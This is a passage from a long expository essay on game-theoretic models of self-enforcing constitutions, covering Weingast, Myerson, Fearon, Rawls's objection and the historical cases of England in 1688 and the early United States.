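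A small extension of the model shows how likely the merchants must think the ruler is to turn on them before they could have a selfish reason to resist. Suppose they think that, if they take the bribe, the ruler will start wronging them next period with probability *q* and never stop, and that otherwise he will keep paying them forever. In each later period they can expect 2*q* + 9(1 − *q*), or 9 − 7*q*, compared with 8 if they resist now. If *q* is 1/7 or less, they have no selfish reason to resist, no matter how patient they are. Where alliances shift, a group now in favour may well think its chance of falling out of favour is higher than 1/7. The chance may seem close to zero to people who share the ruler's religion or language when his victims do not. The ruler can also make resisting look like the more dangerous choice by threatening to wrong the merchants if they side with the farmers.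 Weingast did not consider this strategy, but Cason and Mui examined it in the laboratory.

The punishment also need not last forever. Permanent punishment may seem implausible, because after the merchants have let the farmers down, both groups get 2 in every period and would gain by making up and resisting together. The threat fails if the merchants expect the farmers to forgive them at once. But if the groups spend just one period at the ruler's mercy before they cooperate again, the merchants compare a gain of 2 today with a loss of 6 tomorrow, and they will resist if δ is at least 1/3.

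### What a constitution adds

A constitution can specify when the farmers and merchants should both act. It does not change the numbers in the table, and it makes neither the farmers stronger nor the merchants kinder.

In the game, everybody can see when the ruler has wronged somebody, but in real life people disagree about it. The farmers may regard a new levy on grain as theft, while the merchants may regard it as an ordinary tax that farmers have dodged for years. If the farmers challenge it and the merchants stay at home, the farmers will conclude that the merchants have sold them out and refuse to help when the ruler seizes the merchants' ships. Cooperation breaks down even though both groups meant to defend each other, as it did among the neighbours who disagreed about which snowfalls to clear. The ruler gains from such misunderstandings, so he has good reason to encourage them.

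The groups also disagree about where to set the limits on the ruler. Farmers care most about grain and land, merchants about ships and credit, and each would rather not run risks for the other's concerns. Weingast describes policing rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries of this kind, which citizens find difficult to resolve if each group acts separately. A constitution, or a pact between the leaders of the main groups, can put both sets of concerns on one list. The merchants then have a reason to defend the clause on grain, because the farmers will defend the clause on ships only if the merchants help defend theirs.

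The line must also be public. If the merchants know where it is but doubt that the farmers do, they will hesitate to resist. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists three conditions that economists have broadly set for a self-enforcing constitution. The constitution should publicly establish sufficiently clear limits on the ruler, reflect an exchange that benefits both the ruler and the citizens, and serve all the politically important groups. In Weingast's game, the merchants and the farmers are both important because neither group can stop a transgression without the other.

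In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (1997), Rui de Figueiredo and Weingast found a similar role for constitutions in federations. In their model, member states pay a central government to provide things such as defence, and the government may keep some of the benefit for itself. How much it keeps depends on how the states respond when it takes too much, and many responses are possible. A constitution can lead the states to the response that leaves them with the largest share.

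None of this explains how groups with different interests come to agree on one list. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, argues that constitutions often emerge from crises, and discusses England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and the American founding. In the game, a crisis may help because a ruler who has recently wronged both groups has put them in a stag hunt, where they want the same thing. Merchants whose ships he has just seized also know that it could happen again. As the memory fades, they may come to think the risk is lower, even though the text of the constitution hasn't changed.

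### The other equilibria

The trigger strategies show only that respect for limits can be an equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which the ruler wrongs both groups forever, or the same group forever, however patient everyone is. The folk theorem, a general result that de Figueiredo and Weingast use for federations, implies many more. Under this theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more on average than that player could secure alone. In this game the ruler can secure 6 and each group can secure 2. If the ruler wrongs both groups every second period, the ruler averages 9 and each group averages 5. With enough patience, these regular violations of the constitution can therefore also last indefinitely, because nobody could gain by changing course alone.

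Which of these outcomes occurs depends on what the players expect, and the model takes those expectations as given. It therefore has difficulty explaining the Hungarian governments that Hardin could not explain. Weingast could say that the Socialists of 1994 expected joint resistance if they abused their supermajority and that Viktor Orbán's government did not. That may be true, but the model would fit either outcome, so confirming it would require evidence of what the parties and their opponents believed.

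A quiet country is no easier to interpret, because, as Cason and Mui point out, no transgression ever occurs under Weingast's trigger strategies.

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) report in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that most democratic constitutions fail, and that those adopted between 1789 and 2005 have an estimated half-life of just sixteen years. If constitutions failed at a steady rate, only one in eight would last forty-eight years. Countries replace constitutions for many reasons, so these figures don't measure how often rulers defeat their citizens. Still, anyone who uses Weingast's model to explain a stable constitution is explaining the less common outcome.

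The model is still useful because it rules out some outcomes. If citizens who benefit from a ruler's violations are sure they will never be victims, self-interest will not make them resist, however the constitution is worded. If they fear being next, a clearer constitutional limit should make them more willing to resist. Hardin's theory, which relies on how hard it is to move everyone to new rules, does not distinguish between these cases.

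### Groups made up of many people

Weingast treats each group as a single player. But a real group of farmers has to get thousands of people to turn out, and each might prefer to stay home while the others take the risk. The prisoner's dilemma he avoids between groups can therefore arise within each group.

De Figueiredo and Weingast analyse a problem of this form among the states of a federation, using an earlier model by Bendor and Mookherjee. Each of *n* members can pay 1 towards a common purpose. The payments produce a total benefit of θ times their sum, which all members share equally, including those who paid nothing. Here θ is more than 1, so everyone gains if everyone pays, but each member's share of the benefit from its own payment is less than the payment cost it. Under a trigger strategy, members keep paying only if the group is no larger than

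*n*\* = θ(1 − δ)/(1 − δθ).

With θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.6, the largest group that can cooperate has six members. When δ reaches 2/3, a group of any size can cooperate. Members who are patient enough can therefore cooperate even in a large group, but only if they can see who has failed to contribute, and nobody can check which of a hundred thousand farmers missed a march.

De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that large groups often need a central authority to punish those who shirk, but people resisting that authority can't rely on it to do this. Unions, churches, parties and village councils can do it on a smaller scale, because they know their members and can shame or expel those who stay away. Weingast's model of two united groups is therefore more realistic in a country with many such organisations. A ruler might also do better by breaking up the farmers' union than by bribing the merchants,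 though the game does not give him the first option.

### The ruler's need for support

Weingast assumes that a transgression fails only if both groups challenge it, which means the ruler can stay in power with the support of either group but not if he loses both. The groups face a coordination problem only because he needs the support of just one of them.

| Groups whose support the ruler needs | What stops a transgression | What he does |
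|---|---|---|
| Both | A challenge by either group | Respects the limits, even if the players meet only once |
| One | A challenge by both groups | Depends on the groups' patience and on what they expect |
| Neither | Nothing | Wrongs both groups and pays no bribe |

If the ruler needed the support of both groups, the farmers could stop him alone. They would get 7 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing, so it would not matter what the merchants thought. If he needed neither group, even a joint challenge would fail, and each group would lose 1 by taking part. Both would acquiesce whatever δ was and however clearly the constitution defined the limits on his power, and he would have no reason to bribe anyone.

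With more groups, a ruler who needs fewer supporters can safely mistreat more people, because more groups must resist to stop him. If there are ten groups and he needs the support of three, resistance succeeds only when at least eight join in, so he can wrong seven while paying the other three.

Weingast's earlier paper *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* (1994) is about why governments so often fail to carry out economic reforms that would make everyone richer. In it, he defends the assumption that every regime needs some basis of support. A democratic government needs a majority of voters. Other regimes usually need less than a majority, but he cites earlier research for the view that even repressive ones depend on some groups to stay in power. A regime that attacks its main supporters without winning new ones, as he thinks Zambia's did in the mid-1980s, has to reverse its policy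 or risk falling.

Weingast sorts citizens by how much the regime needs them. The regime can rarely survive without its core supporters, so it looks after them. It often also needs some other groups, which he calls marginal supporters, and they can bargain hard unless they are easy to replace. Some groups support the regime even though it doesn't need them, so it can ignore their interests. It usually treats everyone else as a source of revenue.

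This is a better guide to the merchants' danger than the two-group game, in which they are either victims or beneficiaries. Without deliberately turning against them, the ruler may find another group that will support him for less, or win so much support elsewhere that he no longer needs theirs. Weingast observes that a group whose support becomes unnecessary loses its ability to protect itself. The merchants may therefore regret taking the bribe only when they can no longer resist.

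A ruler who has nothing to fear from large groups of citizens, such as farmers or merchants, might still need the support of his officials. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, consider the administrators who would have to carry out a violation of human rights. If the law is common knowledge among them, it can shape what each expects the others to do when ordered to commit the violation, much as Hume's guards watched one another.

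A ruler's need for support can also change over time. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models leaders who compete for power and must recruit supporters to fight for them. The supporters want a reward after the victory, and a leader who could safely cheat them would recruit few. He does better by bringing them together in a court, where they can depose him if he cheats any of them. This gives a ruler a reason to want limits on himself, which Weingast's game does not. But these limits protect only the supporters, and the leader may need less support once he has beaten his rivals.

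Between the case where the ruler needs one group's support and the case where he needs neither's, joint resistance sometimes works. Suppose that both groups always challenge him and succeed with probability *s*. Counting only the current period, the ruler can expect 8(1 − *s*) if he divides them, 12(1 − *s*) if he wrongs both, and 6 if he respects the limits. He therefore does best to respect the limits when *s* is above ½, and to wrong both groups and save himself the bribe when it is below. A ruler who would lose office for good after one defeat would be more cautious. The groups still gain by challenging together as long as *s* is above 1/6, so between 1/6 and ½ the ruler keeps breaking the limits and the citizens keep fighting him. Below 1/6 they give up, even if each is certain that the other would join in.

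## Later models of what signals a violation and who must act on it

In Weingast's model, the two groups know when the ruler has wronged somebody and whose resistance would stop him. Real citizens are often unsure of both. Resistance by a few hundred officers, for example, may stop a ruler who can ignore a million demonstrators. Later models deal with both kinds of uncertainty.

### A joint boycott

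In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) studied disagreement about wrongdoing in a model of trade with no state to punish anyone. A seller replaces the ruler, two buyers replace the two groups, and a boycott replaces the challenge. The seller can safely cheat one buyer unless both buyers then boycott him.

Suppose a baker and an innkeeper each buy flour from the same miller in every period. Each pays 10 in advance for flour worth 20, and an honest delivery costs the miller 6. If he cheats one of them, he saves 6 today. If only his victim boycotts him in the next period, he loses a profit of 4, which is worth 3.6 today with a discount factor of 0.9. If both boycott him, the loss is worth 7.2 today, so only a joint boycott would deter him from cheating.

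The buyers struggle to act together because each has private standards for what counts as cheating. The baker may regard flour that arrives on a Tuesday as useless because of the way she runs her ovens, and the innkeeper cannot know this. They need a third party to classify deliveries as wrongful or not, though in the model this body cannot punish anyone. Hadfield and Weingast's examples of such bodies include village elders, a merchants' guild and the United States Supreme Court.

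Suppose the miller has cheated the baker. The baker stops buying from the miller for two periods and announces that she is following the elders' rulings. If the innkeeper joins her in the second period, everyone comes to expect a joint boycott whenever the elders call a delivery wrongful, and the miller stops making such deliveries.

The innkeeper joins, although nobody has cheated him, because of what he expects to gain later. Suppose that the miller gets a chance to cheat each buyer in one period out of five and always takes it if he has nothing to fear. Each buyer then averages 0.8 × 20 − 10, or 6, per period. If the elders recognise a share *r* of the wrongs that matter to the innkeeper, joint boycotts would raise his average to 6 + 4*r*. He gives up 6 today to gain 4*r* in every later period, so he will join if

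4*r*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, which means *r* ≥ 1/6 when δ is 0.9.

Whoever resists first has to expect more from the rules than those who follow. The baker gives up two periods of trade and cannot be sure that the innkeeper will join her. If she thinks he will join with probability *p*, the elders must recognise at least 0.35/*p* of the wrongs that matter to her before she will resist. That is about 35 per cent if she is certain he will join and 70 per cent if she thinks the chances are even. If she puts his chance of joining below about 35 per cent, no set of rules would make her start.

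Under Weingast's trigger strategies, the groups stop cooperating after one of them lets a transgression pass. Hadfield and Weingast wanted a better reason for this collapse than an agreed punishment. In their model, people's needs change over time, and a buyer who misses a boycott reveals that the rules no longer suit him. The other buyer then has no reason to expect his help again, so she stops boycotting too. Each buyer joins a boycott partly to show the other that the arrangement is still worth keeping.

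The elders' rulings must be public, because the miller has to know what will set off a boycott and each buyer has to know what the other has heard. Hadfield and Weingast doubt that publishing a list of rules is enough. The innkeeper will have more confidence in the elders if they hear cases openly and let him explain why a delivery that would have satisfied most customers was no good to him.

If the rulings are unclear, a buyer's failure to join a boycott is as easy to misread as the merchants' failure to resist the grain levy. The rules can be complicated as long as somebody can give a final answer. Hadfield and Weingast think this helps explain why an established legal system usually has a single highest court. They prove only that complete clarity is sufficient for cooperation, but they expect buyers could still cooperate with a little ambiguity.

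Stability matters more to the buyers than to the miller, who only needs to know the current rules when he makes a delivery. The innkeeper gives up 6 now for protection later. If the elders recognised half of the wrongs that matter to him, he would recover the 6 only if the rules lasted at least four more periods. Citizens have the same reason to hesitate before taking risks for a right that the government may redefine next year.

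The rules also have to be general, meaning they protect everyone whose help is needed. If the baker proposed rules that covered only bakers' complaints, the innkeeper would not join her. Hadfield and Weingast point out that the rules need not protect anyone else. If a peasant also buys flour, but a boycott by the baker and the innkeeper is still enough to deter the miller, those two can adopt rules that allow him to cheat peasants. The peasant gets protection only if his help might be needed, for example because nobody knows which two of the three customers the miller will be able to sell to next.

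The model avoids the free-rider problem by having only two buyers. Each knows the boycott will fail without them, so neither can leave it to the other. Hadfield and Weingast accept that free riding might destroy cooperation in a larger community, but they expect cooperation to survive where people decide in groups small enough for others to notice who is missing. They also do not explain how the buyers choose the elders over a rival authority. In their later survey of the field, they admit that they cannot yet say how to build legal order where none exists.

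In the model, rules are open, stable and general because enforcement depends on volunteers who would not otherwise take part. A government that can enforce its orders entirely through its own forces does not need to attract volunteers, and Hadfield and Weingast suspect that its law would be hard to distinguish from dictatorial command.

### Athens, courts and newspaper editors

Hadfield and Weingast, with Federica Carugati, later applied their model to ancient Athens, which kept legal order with very little central enforcement. Athens had no public prosecutors and hardly any police. Any citizen could bring many kinds of prosecution, and juries of several hundred citizens decided cases by vote. The winner of a private lawsuit usually had to collect what he was owed himself, but he could expect more help from his neighbours and less resistance from the loser after hundreds of jurors had publicly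 found in his favour.

Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, argues that the juries also let Athenians show one another that they were prepared to uphold the law. Athenians had good reason to doubt each other's commitment after oligarchies briefly overthrew the democracy in 411 and 404 BC. When the democrats returned to power, they kept to an amnesty that barred them from taking revenge, because they wanted a legal order that everyone could rely on later.

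Athenian law protected the people needed to enforce it, much as the flour rules protected the baker and the innkeeper. Gowder observes that male citizens, including the poorest, had equal legal rights, and had the arms and numbers to make magistrates and the rich comply. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were not needed for enforcement and did not have equal rights. Even citizens could lose their protection in a panic. In 415 BC, during the long conflict with Sparta, unknown men mutilated the city's statues of Hermes. Many Athenians took this as a sign of an oligarchic plot, which Gowder thinks they feared more than damage to the legal system.

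Athens is stronger evidence that law can work without police than that subjects can restrain a ruler. The citizens who sat on its juries also voted in its assembly, so the enforcers and the government were largely the same people.

Gowder applies the same reasoning to modern courts, which offers an answer to Levinson's puzzle about why people with guns submit to people with gavels. A citizen who thinks the president has broken the law may not know whether others agree. When the Supreme Court rules against the president, it gives everyone the same answer at once. Politicians obey because they expect voters to act on the ruling, so visible punishment is rare. The judges need not be an elite or have the power to strike down laws. Gowder points to countries where courts can only declare that a law violates rights, but legislatures have sometimes changed the law anyway.

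Gowder even suggests that a newspaper editor could do the court's job if the public had come to trust her judgment and to punish politicians she condemned. Her verdict would have no effect if nobody were prepared to act on it, and the same is true of independent judges' rulings. Gowder therefore expects a general commitment to the law to come before effective courts, which can strengthen that commitment but cannot create it from nothing. A ruler could respond to any such authority by setting up a rival editor or packing the court. The model of the two buyers shows why this could work. Once the buyers consult different elders, neither knows when the other will boycott.

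### Elections as a signal

People can use an election as a signal of when to act, without having to trust anyone's opinion. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), the political scientist James Fearon considers citizens who each observe a different part of the government's performance. One has a road that nobody repairs, and another has a son in a badly run army. Each may be dissatisfied without knowing how many others are, so the threat of a joint protest against bad government is weak.

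An electoral calendar gives citizens something much easier to agree on than how well the government has performed. If the constitution calls for a vote in May and none is held, everyone can see it, including people who thought the government was doing well. Citizens may therefore be able to coordinate on punishing a cancelled election even if they could never do so for poor performance.

The vote also combines what citizens know. If each of 1,001 citizens has a 60 per cent chance of judging the government's performance correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is almost always right. Because the result is public, each citizen learns how many others were dissatisfied. A ruler has a reason to govern well when he expects that cancelling the vote would lead to an uprising and that holding it after governing badly would lead to his defeat.

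Fearon examines two ways this can fail. A party that loses the vote but still controls the army may prefer to fight, and it may not believe the winners' promises to treat it well if it leaves. A ruler can also cheat subtly. Blatant fraud signals a violation much as a cancelled election does, because everybody recognises it. But if officials add a few thousand ballots in remote districts, the losers may be furious without knowing how many other people believe them. Organisations that can measure fraud and announce their findings, such as independent election monitors, can restore the signal. Fearon shows that an incumbent may then prefer to commit himself to fair elections.

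A fixed election date is one of the clearest limits a constitution can set, but it covers only one kind of violation. A ruler who holds every election on time can still jail journalists or take land from a minority, and an election will do little to stop him if most voters approve.

### A law that covers almost everything

If clear limits help citizens to resist, a body of law that covers more of what rulers do should help them more. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2023) uses this idea to explain a difference between European and Muslim political thought. European writers from Plato onwards discussed institutions that might restrain a ruler. The paper finds no comparable tradition among Muslim thinkers between the seventh and eighteenth centuries, although these thinkers worried about tyranny and had read some of the same Greek books. It attributes the difference to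 Islamic law, which covered matters such as taxation, contracts and war, so believers could often see for themselves when a ruler had broken it.

In their model, a ruler chooses a policy and citizens decide whether to revolt. Some rulers share the majority's aims and others do not. If religious law covers the question, citizens know which policy is right. If it does not, they have to guess from the ruler's choice, and they never become confident enough to revolt over a policy they suspect is wrong. A ruler who does not share the majority's aims therefore does as he likes on questions outside the law.

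On questions within it, a wrong policy provokes a revolt that succeeds with probability

γ(1 − *T*/*M*).

Here *M* is the majority's share of the population, *T* is the share that must join for a revolt to succeed, and γ measures the satisfaction people get from taking part in a successful revolt against a bad policy. The term in brackets is the chance of success as judged by someone undecided between joining and staying out, who treats every level of turnout among the majority as equally likely. Suppose *T* is 0.6 and γ is 0.8. The revolt succeeds 32 per cent of the time if everybody belongs to the majority but only 16 per cent if three-quarters do, so knowing that the ruler has broken the law is much less useful in a divided society.

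This affects how much people gain from dividing power. Gitmez and colleagues compare a single ruler with a pair, either of whom can block a bad policy. Suppose that half of all potential rulers are bad, that a right policy is worth 1 to the majority and a wrong one −1, and that fear of revolt stops bad rulers from choosing wrong policies wherever the law applies. Adding the second ruler is then worth (1 − *p*)/4, where *p* is the share of questions that the law covers. This gain is 0.2 if the law covers a fifth of questions and 0.05 if it covers four-fifths. If delays and administration reduce the gain by 0.1, the second ruler is worth having only where the law is narrow. Gitmez and colleagues infer that Muslim scholars had less reason to design such institutions because Islamic law was broad. They think the same explanation fits ancient Jewish political thought, where divine law was also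 broad.

The model's main weakness is its reliance on γ. Each citizen is too small to affect the outcome, so nobody has a material reason to join, and if γ were zero nobody would. Gitmez and colleagues therefore assume the willingness to resist that Weingast tried to derive from self-interest. They can defend this assumption for a tradition that made "commanding right and forbidding wrong" a duty, but the result depends on people having taken that duty seriously.

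The historical evidence is also mixed. Gitmez and colleagues cite the historian Samuel Finer's count, in which the Caliphate suffered a violent incident every 7.4 years on average between the seventh and tenth centuries, compared with every 16.7 years in Byzantium. This fits their view that Muslims relied on revolt to discipline rulers. But it also suggests that the threat of revolt often failed to deter rulers, since a fully effective threat would never have to be carried out.

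Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney offer another explanation, based on how rulers raised troops. European kings depended on local elites for soldiers, and those elites could demand limits on the king in return. Muslim rulers used mamluks, slave soldiers brought in from elsewhere, and so had less need to bargain with powerful people at home. On this account, subjects could have recognised every abuse and still lacked the power to stop it. The two explanations are compatible, because Blaydes and Chaney explain why the institutions did not develop, while Gitmez and colleagues try to explain why scholars did not even propose them.

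### The leader's court

Mamluks still had to be paid, and they could turn on a ruler who cheated them. Myerson uses his model of a leader and his court to work out when the supporters whose cooperation keeps a leader in power can trust him to pay them. Myerson calls these supporters captains. The leader promises them an income for as long as he rules.

In Myerson's example, power brings the leader 90 a year, challengers arrive every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. Everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. If the leader and his rival have 30 captains each, either is equally likely to win. A captain will then fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year, so the leader must promise his 30 captains 75 of his 90. Keeping that promise is worth 100 to him in total, allowing for the chance that he loses a future battle.

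The leader's gain from breaking his promise depends on what the captains can do together. Suppose they talk to each other and all abandon him if he cheats any of them, but he stays in power until the next challenger arrives. He can then keep the whole 90 a year until then, which is worth 360. Since 360 is far more than 100, no captain would believe his promises. Myerson calls this a weak court. A strong court can depose the leader as soon as he cheats, so cheating is worth nothing to him and the captains can believe his promise.

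A leader whose captains never communicate with each other is in an even worse position, because he can cheat them one at a time and each victim can withdraw only his own support. In Myerson's example, such a leader could recruit nobody if his rivals had more than about 12 captains. Myerson's leader can bind himself, which Hobbes thought a sovereign could not do, by giving his captains a court, and he often cannot win power without one.

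The captains also need a reason not to make false accusations. In the example, a captain's place at court is worth 10 to him in peacetime, and he would lose it if the court fell into general distrust. So he complains only if the leader has already cheated him and left him with nothing to lose. Even his unexplained absence from court can warn the others.

Myerson calls the standards that the captains enforce the leader's personal constitution, and he argues that every other constitution rests on one. Because this contract is with the captains and not with the public, the leader can cheat people whom the court regards as outsiders without losing the captains' confidence. The captains may not want to admit more people either. If they had no leader and shared the revenue equally, each newcomer would take a full share. In the example, they would settle on a group of 18, even though a larger one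 would be stronger in battle.

The public can still benefit from this arrangement indirectly. The captains can treat any act as a breach of trust, including a violation of the written constitution. Myerson thinks this is most likely where the leader regularly proclaimed his loyalty to the constitution while recruiting them. If he then violates it, they may wonder which of his other promises he will break. This gives a written constitution some force even where the public cannot organise, but it depends on the captains seeing a link between the public's rights and their own rewards. They may see no link if the ruler closes newspapers but still pays them on time.

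Myerson supports this with the history of English common law, which began to develop around 1160, when Henry II needed to assure the former followers of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. Kings later extended its protections to more people. Myerson also accepts the view that military competition drove many extensions of political rights, because states needed more people to fight for them.

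Stalin is a difficult case for Myerson's model, because he killed many of his own senior supporters and still died in office. Myerson replies that a tyrant can make his courtiers so suspicious that they no longer dare to speak to one another, and the court becomes a set of separate individuals again. He regards such tyrannies as exceptions, because nobody would have helped Stalin to power if they had foreseen what he would do. That may be right about the original supporters, but it did not protect them once he was in power. In the model, Myerson assumes that new challengers always arrive, which keeps a leader dependent on his captains.

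### Low stakes, clear lines and room to change

*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) builds on earlier work by Mittal and Weingast. It argues that a constitution lasts only if it lowers the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful elites, creates focal points that help citizens act together against officials, and allows its rules to adapt over time.

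When parties lose less by being out of office, a constitution can survive even if citizens are less likely to stop a violation. Suppose a patient party gets 10 for each year in office and 6 for each year out of it, and expects to govern half the time. Keeping to the constitution is then worth an average of 8 a year. If the party tries to stay in office permanently, it gets 10 a year if it succeeds and nothing if the citizens stop it, so it does better to keep to the rules if the chance of being stopped is at least 1/5. If winners routinely seize the losers' property, so that a year out of office is worth only 2, the average falls to 6 and the chance of being stopped has to be at least 2/5.

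Constitutions lower the stakes by protecting what people care about most from the outcome of the next election. Jacobi and colleagues cite the clause of the United States Constitution that restricts the government's power to take private property. They argue that its framers, writing when few state constitutions had a similar clause, meant it both to reassure property owners and to give citizens a clear limit to defend. The property it protected included enslaved people, which fits Hardin's account of the framers' concessions to Southern planters.

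Adaptation is harder to reconcile with the rest. The baker and the innkeeper needed stable rules, but their needs also changed, and one of them would eventually find a rule that never changed not worth defending with a boycott. An easily amended constitution can keep up, but it also lets a ruler present a violation as a reform. A fixed amendment procedure helps because people can check whether the ruler followed it. That helps little against a ruler with enough votes to amend whatever he wants, as Viktor Orbán's government had in Hungary.

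The most dangerous changes may be in who has the power to enforce the rules. Gowder imagines a feudal kingdom where the law protects only the nobles, because the king depends on their soldiers. Once the king builds his own army, the nobles can no longer stop him alone, so they must either win over the merchants by extending the law's protection to them or risk a dictatorship. Gowder infers that laws serving a broad group should survive more shocks than laws serving a narrow one, if the broad group can coordinate equally well. That is a big assumption, because bigger groups are usually harder to coordinate, though he thinks law and mutual trust reduce the difference.

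### Rawls's objection

For much the same reason, the philosopher John Rawls thought self-interest was a poor foundation for a constitution. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he used the term modus vivendi for a settlement that each side accepts only because it serves that side's interests. He compared it to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each observes the treaty while it has to, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances change. Rawls preferred an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles because they think them just. People who keep the rules because they think them just will not abandon them merely because they have become stronger.

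Some recent political theorists answer Rawls with the formal models of self-enforcing democracy. Unlike a treaty, which does not control how strong each state becomes, a democratic constitution creates the offices that give people power and provides for those offices to change hands. A party that accepts the constitution has already allowed for spending time both in government and in opposition, so an election victory gives it no new reason to break the rules. If it tries, other citizens have an interest in stopping it. These theorists also argue that self-interest can support much of the conduct that Rawls expected only from people with moral principles. Citizens who want others to defend their rights have to defend other people's and accept defeats and compromises.

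This is a good answer where power changes hands through elections. If the party in the earlier calculation, which receives 6 for each year out of office, came to believe that it would never win again, it would still keep to the rules as long as the chance of being stopped was at least 2/5. A constitution can therefore survive even when one party expects always to lose, provided the stakes are low and the public is alert.

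The answer is much weaker when the means of resistance change. If the chance of being stopped falls from 1/2 to 1/10, trying to keep office permanently is worth 9 a year, and even a party that expects to win every other election does better by trying. This change need not come from an election. Gowder's examples of possible causes include new sources of revenue that let a ruler buy off part of the population, foreign powers that support him, and technology that helps him centralise control. Rawls's comparison with a treaty fits these cases well, because the constitution did not create the new power and may have no way to regulate it.

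The reply is also strong partly because a self-enforcing constitution, by definition, survives any change that the powerful groups have already taken into account. The definition does not establish whether a particular country has such a constitution.

Moral commitment might fill part of the gap. Gowder argues that people who think the law treats them as equals will often defend it without calculating what they gain, and that people whom it insults may reject it even when it serves their interests. Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could become an overlapping consensus if its institutions worked well for long enough. But principles restrain a ruler only if he holds them himself or if people who can still stop him, such as his captains, hold them. Citizens' own principles don't protect them once they have lost the means to resist.

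## Case studies of rulers checked and unchecked, from 1688 to 2026

The models of joint resistance raise four questions about any real confrontation: whether the ruler crossed a clear line, who had to act together to stop him, what those who gained from the transgression did, and whose cooperation he needed. This section starts with England in 1688 because Weingast used it to illustrate his model.

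### England, 1688 to 1689

In the Glorious Revolution, the English replaced King James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. Weingast's two groups are the Whigs and the Tories. These parties had formed about ten years earlier in a quarrel over whether James, a Catholic, should inherit the throne from his brother, Charles II. The Whigs wanted Parliament to exclude him. The Tories defended hereditary succession and the Church of England, and feared that exclusion would start another civil war.

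Charles took advantage of the quarrel. He dissolved his last Parliament in 1681 and ruled without one until he died in 1685. He also made towns that the Whigs controlled, including London, give up their charters, and issued new ones that put Tories in charge. The Tories took the offices and did not object. They had little reason to fear the same treatment, since the king needed their support and agreed with them about the succession.

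James began his reign with a Parliament full of Tories, who voted him a large income for life. But he wanted Catholics to be able to hold office, and when the Tories would not repeal the laws against it, he suspended those laws on his own authority. He dismissed Tory magistrates and changed the town charters again, this time at the Tories' expense. To make up for the support he was losing, he courted the Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and had mostly sided with the Whigs. Some accepted his favours. In a pamphlet of 1687, the Marquess of Halifax warned Dissenters that they were to be "hugged now, only that you may be the better squeezed at another time." Halifax was asking them to make the same calculation as the merchants in Weingast's game.

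On 30 June 1688 seven prominent men, Tories as well as Whigs, secretly invited William of Orange to intervene against James II. They told him that nineteen people in twenty wanted a change, and that many would rise if somebody protected them until they could organise. The seven had a motive to exaggerate, but the obstacle they described was a coordination problem. William landed in November with about 15,000 soldiers. James had a larger army, but several senior officers deserted him, and by the end of December he had fled to France.

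It is hard to say how much the English achieved by acting together in 1688, because a Dutch army invaded. Inviting an invader and then not fighting him takes less coordination than an uprising. But the Tories' change of sides probably mattered a great deal. When the Duke of Monmouth, a Protestant claimant to the throne, landed in 1685, most Tories still backed James, and his army crushed the rebellion within weeks.

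In February 1689, before the two houses of Parliament offered William and Mary the crown, a clerk read the couple a Declaration of Rights. It listed James II's offences and declared it illegal to suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about how James had lost the throne and whether subjects could ever remove a king. But the Declaration listed acts that both could recognise and would treat as transgressions, such as raising a tax that Parliament had not approved.

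Other parts of the list were less useful as signals. The Declaration required Parliaments to meet "frequently" but set no interval, so William could interpret the word as he liked. In 1693 he vetoed a bill requiring an election at least every three years, but accepted a similar one the following year.

He probably gave way because he needed money. He was fighting an expensive war with France, and Parliament, which regretted giving James an income for life, now voted much of its money for short periods. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises an influential article in which Douglass North and Weingast describe two ways a ruler can make promises believable. He can build a record of keeping them, or he can be subject to rules that give him no room to break them. They thought the first very rare, because wars and debts eventually push rulers into breaking their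 word. A king who must ask for taxes every year is constrained in the second way even if his subjects have forgotten the Declaration, so the good behaviour of later monarchs does not show that the text restrained them.

In *Political and Institutional Development in England*, Koyama (2026) used data on 750 members of Parliament from the Restoration period to study how elite coalitions formed and broke apart. He concludes that the revolution and the settlement that followed in 1702 did less to secure property rights than to establish a solid elite coalition, in which the Whigs and most Tories had only minor differences. This supports Weingast's view that agreement between the two parties was crucial. But if the agreement took more than a decade to settle, the Declaration of 1689 was only one step towards it. The agreement also excluded Catholics from power, and Parliament soon barred them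 from the throne.

### The United States to 1861

The Whigs and Tories needed each other to stop a king, but according to Weingast (2002) in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, the slaveholding South in the early United States had a way to protect itself without allies. The Constitution made concessions to planters on the slave trade and on people who escaped slavery. It also left most property law to the states, prevented Congress from using direct taxes to single out slaveholders, and counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. Weingast argues that even together, these clauses could not have held off a determined antislavery majority.

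Weingast argues that the main protection for slavery was an unwritten rule that free states and slave states should be equal in number. Because every state has two senators, Southern senators could then block any bill by themselves. Northern politicians who attacked slavery would suffer politically and achieve nothing, so most of them left it alone. In Weingast's game, this means the government needed the support of both sections, so each could resist it without the other's help. The rule also lowered the stakes of presidential elections, one of the three conditions for stability that he later set out with Jacobi and Mittal.

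| Year | Free states | Slave states | Latest admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1796 | 8 | 8 | Tennessee |
| 1803 | 9 | 8 | Ohio |
| 1812 | 9 | 9 | Louisiana |
| 1821 | 12 | 12 | Missouri |
| 1837 | 13 | 13 | Michigan |
| 1848 | 15 | 15 | Wisconsin |
| 1850 | 16 | 15 | California |
| 1859 | 18 | 15 | Oregon |

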